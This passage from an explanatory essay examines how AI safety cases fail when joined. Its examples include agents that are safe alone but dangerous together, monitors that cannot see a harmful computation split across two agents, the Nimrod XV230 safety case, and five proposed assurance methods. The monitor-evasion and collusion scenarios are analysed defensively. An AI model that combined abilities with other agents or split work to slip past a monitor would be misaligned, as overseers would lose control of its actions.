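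In Spera's model, a system has a set of abilities and rules by which abilities produce further ones. A rule applies only when the system has every ability the rule requires. The *closure* of a set of abilities $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is everything the system can reach from $A$ by applying the rules until they add nothing new. The set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Suppose there are three abilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, and only $f$ is forbidden. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$. One agent has $u_1$ and the other has $u_2$.

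- The first agent lacks $u_2$, so the rule never applies. $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$, and the agent is safe.
- The second agent lacks $u_1$, so $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}$, and it is also safe.
- Together they satisfy the rule. $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$, which contains $f$, so the pair is unsafe.

For example, if one agent can read confidential files but cannot contact anyone, and the other can send messages but cannot read the files, together they can leak the files.

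The example depends on a rule with more than one input. If every rule had a single input, anything the pair reached would follow from one starting ability, and the agent with that ability could have reached it alone.

Spera acknowledges that the effect isn't new. Logicians knew that combining sets of facts can yield consequences that neither set has, and security specialists have long dealt with attackers who combine two harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera states the result for AI agents and checks how often its main condition, a step that requires several abilities at once, occurs in practice. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools, 42.6% had at least one such step. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, like booking a flight, so the figure doesn't show that dangerous combinations are common.

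The result rules out arguing that a system is safe because each agent passed its test for dangerous abilities. It has weaker implications for safety cases in general. In Spera's example, the conditional claim for the first agent is that it can't produce $f$ *if nobody supplies $u_2$*. Joining it to the second agent makes that assumption false. The failure therefore comes from an unmet assumption, which a reviewer could catch if the safety case listed it.

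A different guarantee, that the agent that reads files never passes their contents to any other agent, could survive the join and would prevent a leak by this route. Spera writes that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design", but this holds only if the design leaves the rules of combination unchanged. An agent that reliably refuses to share its files changes those rules. Showing that it is reliable would be the hard part.

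Spera also shows that checking a group of agents can be easy once someone has listed the smallest dangerous combinations of abilities. The reviewer pools the agents' abilities and looks for any combination on the list. Compiling the list is hard because the number of such combinations can grow exponentially with the number of abilities. The method also requires a complete set of abilities and rules, which nobody has for a large language model.

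The model leaves out conflicts over correction authority. In it, taking an ability away from a safe system can never make the system unsafe. That makes sense for dangerous abilities but not for protective ones, such as the bank agent's ability to hold a payment.

### Results on groups of agents from November 2026

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) extends the problem to agents that exchange messages. It constructs agents that are each safe in isolation. Some only send a number, and others act dangerously only when they receive their own particular number. A sender and a receiver are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match.

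This means no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows both pairs must include all four agents. But that list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. Even good certificates for each agent can't replace a check of the combination.

Monitoring has a similar limit. Franco and Gershenson show that two agents can together carry out a dangerous computation even though neither agent's part is dangerous. A monitor assigned to one agent would detect nothing to block, even if it could recognise every dangerous program. A monitor covering both agents would at least have the relevant information, but the agents may belong to different companies with their own safety systems. A joined case would then need an agreement to share records, or a guarantee about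 what each agent accepts from the other.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that checking a large group of agents can be intractable even when each agent is simple enough to check completely. This is a worst-case result about agents built for the proof, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agents combine badly. They say the result rules out complete verification but not safe agents.

In experiments, Wang and Mannby (2026, *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*) found that strong agents that rarely made an error alone made it much more often when they relied on a weaker helper's report, but hardly more often when the helper was equally strong. A safety case for the strong agent would therefore need to specify which helpers it may use, and someone would have to test the agent with them.

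### The Nimrod safety case

People can create the same gaps without AI. On 2 September 2006, a British air force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot air pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, was supposed to find such dangers.

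BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod safety case. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team commissioned the work, accepted it and completed the final phase itself.

| Organisation | Role | What it took for granted | What the review found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | wrote most of the case | that the aircraft was safe already | It left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. |
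| QinetiQ | checked it | that BAE Systems had done the analysis properly | It supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports. |
| Nimrod project team | accepted and finished it | that the other two had done their jobs | It didn't read the reports carefully, and it rated the fire hazard from the hot pipe as tolerable. |

All this rested on everyone's assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so people treated the safety case as paperwork. A long record is evidence of safety, but nobody had asked whether this one was strong enough to rule out a rare fire, or whether later modifications to the aircraft had made it less relevant.

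This arrangement nominally had three barriers, but all three organisations believed that the aircraft was safe, and two of them relied on work they hadn't properly read. If each had an independent 10% chance of missing a serious hazard, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. The actual chance was probably much closer to that of a single careless organisation missing it.

The Nimrod crash shows how a bad part of a safety case can pass through two more parties. It isn't a pure example of sound cases failing when joined, because Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had done its part badly from the start. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the crash as a warning that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise when people adopt the documents without the attitude behind them.

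### What the proposed methods would catch

Engineers and AI researchers have proposed several methods that could help join safety cases. The table rates how well five of them address the four failures in the bank example and harm that only a combination of agents can cause. Nobody appears to have tested any of the five on safety cases from different AI companies, so the ratings are judgements based on how the methods work.

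| Method | Mismatched scope | Unmet assumption | Circular support | Conflicting correction authority | Harm only in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular cases with contracts | yes | yes, if written down | yes, if someone traces every link | only if the contract covers emergencies | only if written down |
| Composable templates | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Whole-system argument | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly |
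| Confidence methods | no | only as a stated doubt | no | no | no |
| Proof-carrying contracts | yes, for actions under the contract | yes, if written down | partly | partly | not across separate contracts |

#### Modular cases with contracts

Each module in a modular safety case lists its guarantees and assumptions. A *contract* between modules records which guarantee meets which assumption. The conditions of use in railway and industrial standards specify only what the customer must provide, while a contract also records that the customer provides it.

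Once the parties have written everything down, a computer program could do much of the checking. It could list every assumption that has no guarantee or evidence attached, which would expose the bank's outdated list of fraudulent accounts. It could also follow the links from each assumption to its support and report any loop, such as the one between the agent and the clerks. A person would then have to decide whether the loop was harmless.

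The shutdown problem is easier to miss, because people tend to write contracts about normal operation. The bank's contract would have to state that the holds survive a shutdown. More generally, the parties should ask what else each emergency action would disable.

No contract can reveal an assumption that nobody thought of. In the Nimrod case, people didn't look harder at the entries they had because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and that assumption wasn't itself an entry to check.

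#### CSIRO's composable templates

Lee and colleagues, mostly at the Australian research agency CSIRO, offer a library of templates that writers can combine into a full safety case. Separate templates might cover newly discovered abilities, a comparison with human workers, and updates to the model. They say writers can update each part of the case independently and still trace it to the overall claim.

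Their templates prompt authors to state the limits within which a claim holds, which helps with scope. But they include no rule for comparing one module's assumptions with another's guarantees. Updating modules independently could make this problem worse, because a change that is harmless within one module may break something another module relies on.

One of their illustrations comes close to addressing the problem. It concludes that a document-evaluation system is safe because it passed four layers of checks: policy, testing, controls and monitoring. One condition is that someone has verified all the interfaces between the layers, but the evidence listed covers only the layers themselves.

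The worked case doesn't test composition either, because it uses only one pattern. It concerns a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers who score companies' bids for contracts. There are no correct scores to compare with, so Lee and colleagues argue that the new arrangement is at least as consistent as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI reviewer and 3.0% with two humans. They conclude that the department can safely adopt the system.

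The numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. A difference of 0.2 percentage points on 200 bids is less than half a bid. Lee and colleagues also say that the 2.8% rate is below their 5% limit with 95% confidence. That doesn't follow if each bid counts as one yes-or-no result, because a system with a true rate of 5% would produce six or fewer inconsistent bids in 200 about 12% of the time.

The pilot also contains a joining problem that the case doesn't address. The AI system is meant to give the remaining human assessments and justifications. If the human reads these first and tends to agree with them, the measured inconsistency will fall, but the second check will become almost useless because the two reviewers will share their errors, like the two barriers that fail together.

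#### York's whole-system argument

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, starts with the complete system in its setting instead of with separate components. The top module covers ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it are modules for the safety of the system and then for the AI models inside it. Safety requirements pass down from one level to the next, and evidence passes back up.

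They illustrate this with an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that a sudden large change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can harm a patient. The original model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3%. Researchers turned the medical hazard into a penalty in the model's training, and the rate fell to 8%. A separate safety case for the model might never have measured the size of dose changes, because the reason to do so comes from the hospital. (The new rate is still well over twice the clinicians', so the link helps people find a problem without showing that what remains is acceptable.)

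Starting from the whole system is the best protection against mismatched scope. For the bank, the method would begin with all invoices, including the foreign ones. The system module must also include an argument that the system stays safe outside its normal operating conditions, which should prompt somebody to ask what happens to the held payments after a shutdown.

The method works best when one organisation can inspect the whole system. A bank that rents a model from another company can write the upper modules, but it has to take much of the model's module on trust. The developer, in turn, doesn't know what its customers will use a general-purpose model for. Habli and colleagues recognise this problem and call for case studies on actual systems. Their own examples range from a dressing robot to a satellite that detects wildfires, but none follows a single system through every module.

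#### Assurance 2.0's confidence methods

Barrett and colleagues apply two ways of calculating confidence in an argument. The "product" method multiplies the confidence in each part and assumes that the doubts are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds the doubts together to give a lower limit on confidence, whether or not the doubts are independent. For three needed claims at 95% each, the two methods give the 85.7% and 85% above. The sum of doubts is the better choice for a joined case, because the parties usually can't show independence and lose little by not assuming it.

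Of the five methods, this is the only one designed to keep small doubts from disappearing when people join cases. But it can't detect a missing assumption, because an assumption that isn't in the argument has no number and so doesn't lower the calculated confidence. In a circular argument, each party would enter its confidence in the other's check, and the calculation would use both figures as if evidence supported them.

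Barrett and colleagues also make a distinction that a customer could easily lose. A weather forecaster's prediction is one thing, and how often the forecaster turns out to be right is another. In the same way, a safety case might claim that the yearly risk of a disaster is below 0.1%, and a reviewer might be 95% confident in the argument for that claim. If nothing is known about the risk when the argument is wrong, the overall risk could be as high as

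$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 5.1\%$$

That is an extreme upper limit, but nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument, so a customer who copied only the 0.1% into its own case would leave out the more important number.

#### Proof-carrying contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking each action before an agent takes it, whereas the other methods check arguments. The parties write their agreement in a formal language. To use a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps every clause of it. The Airlock, a program that controls the agent's only access to the outside world, checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

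In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If it tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency commission, it can't prove that the booking satisfies the contract, so the booking doesn't go through. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions.

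The guarantee also depends on the proof checker and the Airlock's software working, and on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that each remaining assumption be "assigned to whoever answers for it". That would help the bank a good deal, because a named person would have to answer for the list of fraudulent accounts.

Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct a contract that specifies the wrong condition. The hotel clause refers to a recorded rating from an AI model that both parties chose in advance, and that rating counts as the truth. If the model gives a dangerous hotel an 8, the agent can prove that the booking complies. Any substitution of a measurable claim for the one people care about has the same weakness.

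Their construction also covers only one agent under one contract. Suppose the family has €3,000 and hires two agents, each with its own limit of €2,000. Each agent can prove that all its payments comply with its contract, yet together they can commit €4,000. A single contract covering both agents would prevent this, but somebody would have to notice that the two budgets were connected. When the agents belong to different companies and serve different customers, there may be nobody responsible for checking for such connections.

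Naming who is responsible for an assumption doesn't make it true either. The Nimrod safety case was flawed even though separate named organisations were responsible for writing, checking and accepting it. For the bank's list, "the fraud team is responsible" would be a weak entry. A stronger one would require the fraud team to update the list every day and give the company a record of each update, and would require the agent to stop paying invoices if the latest record is more than a day old.
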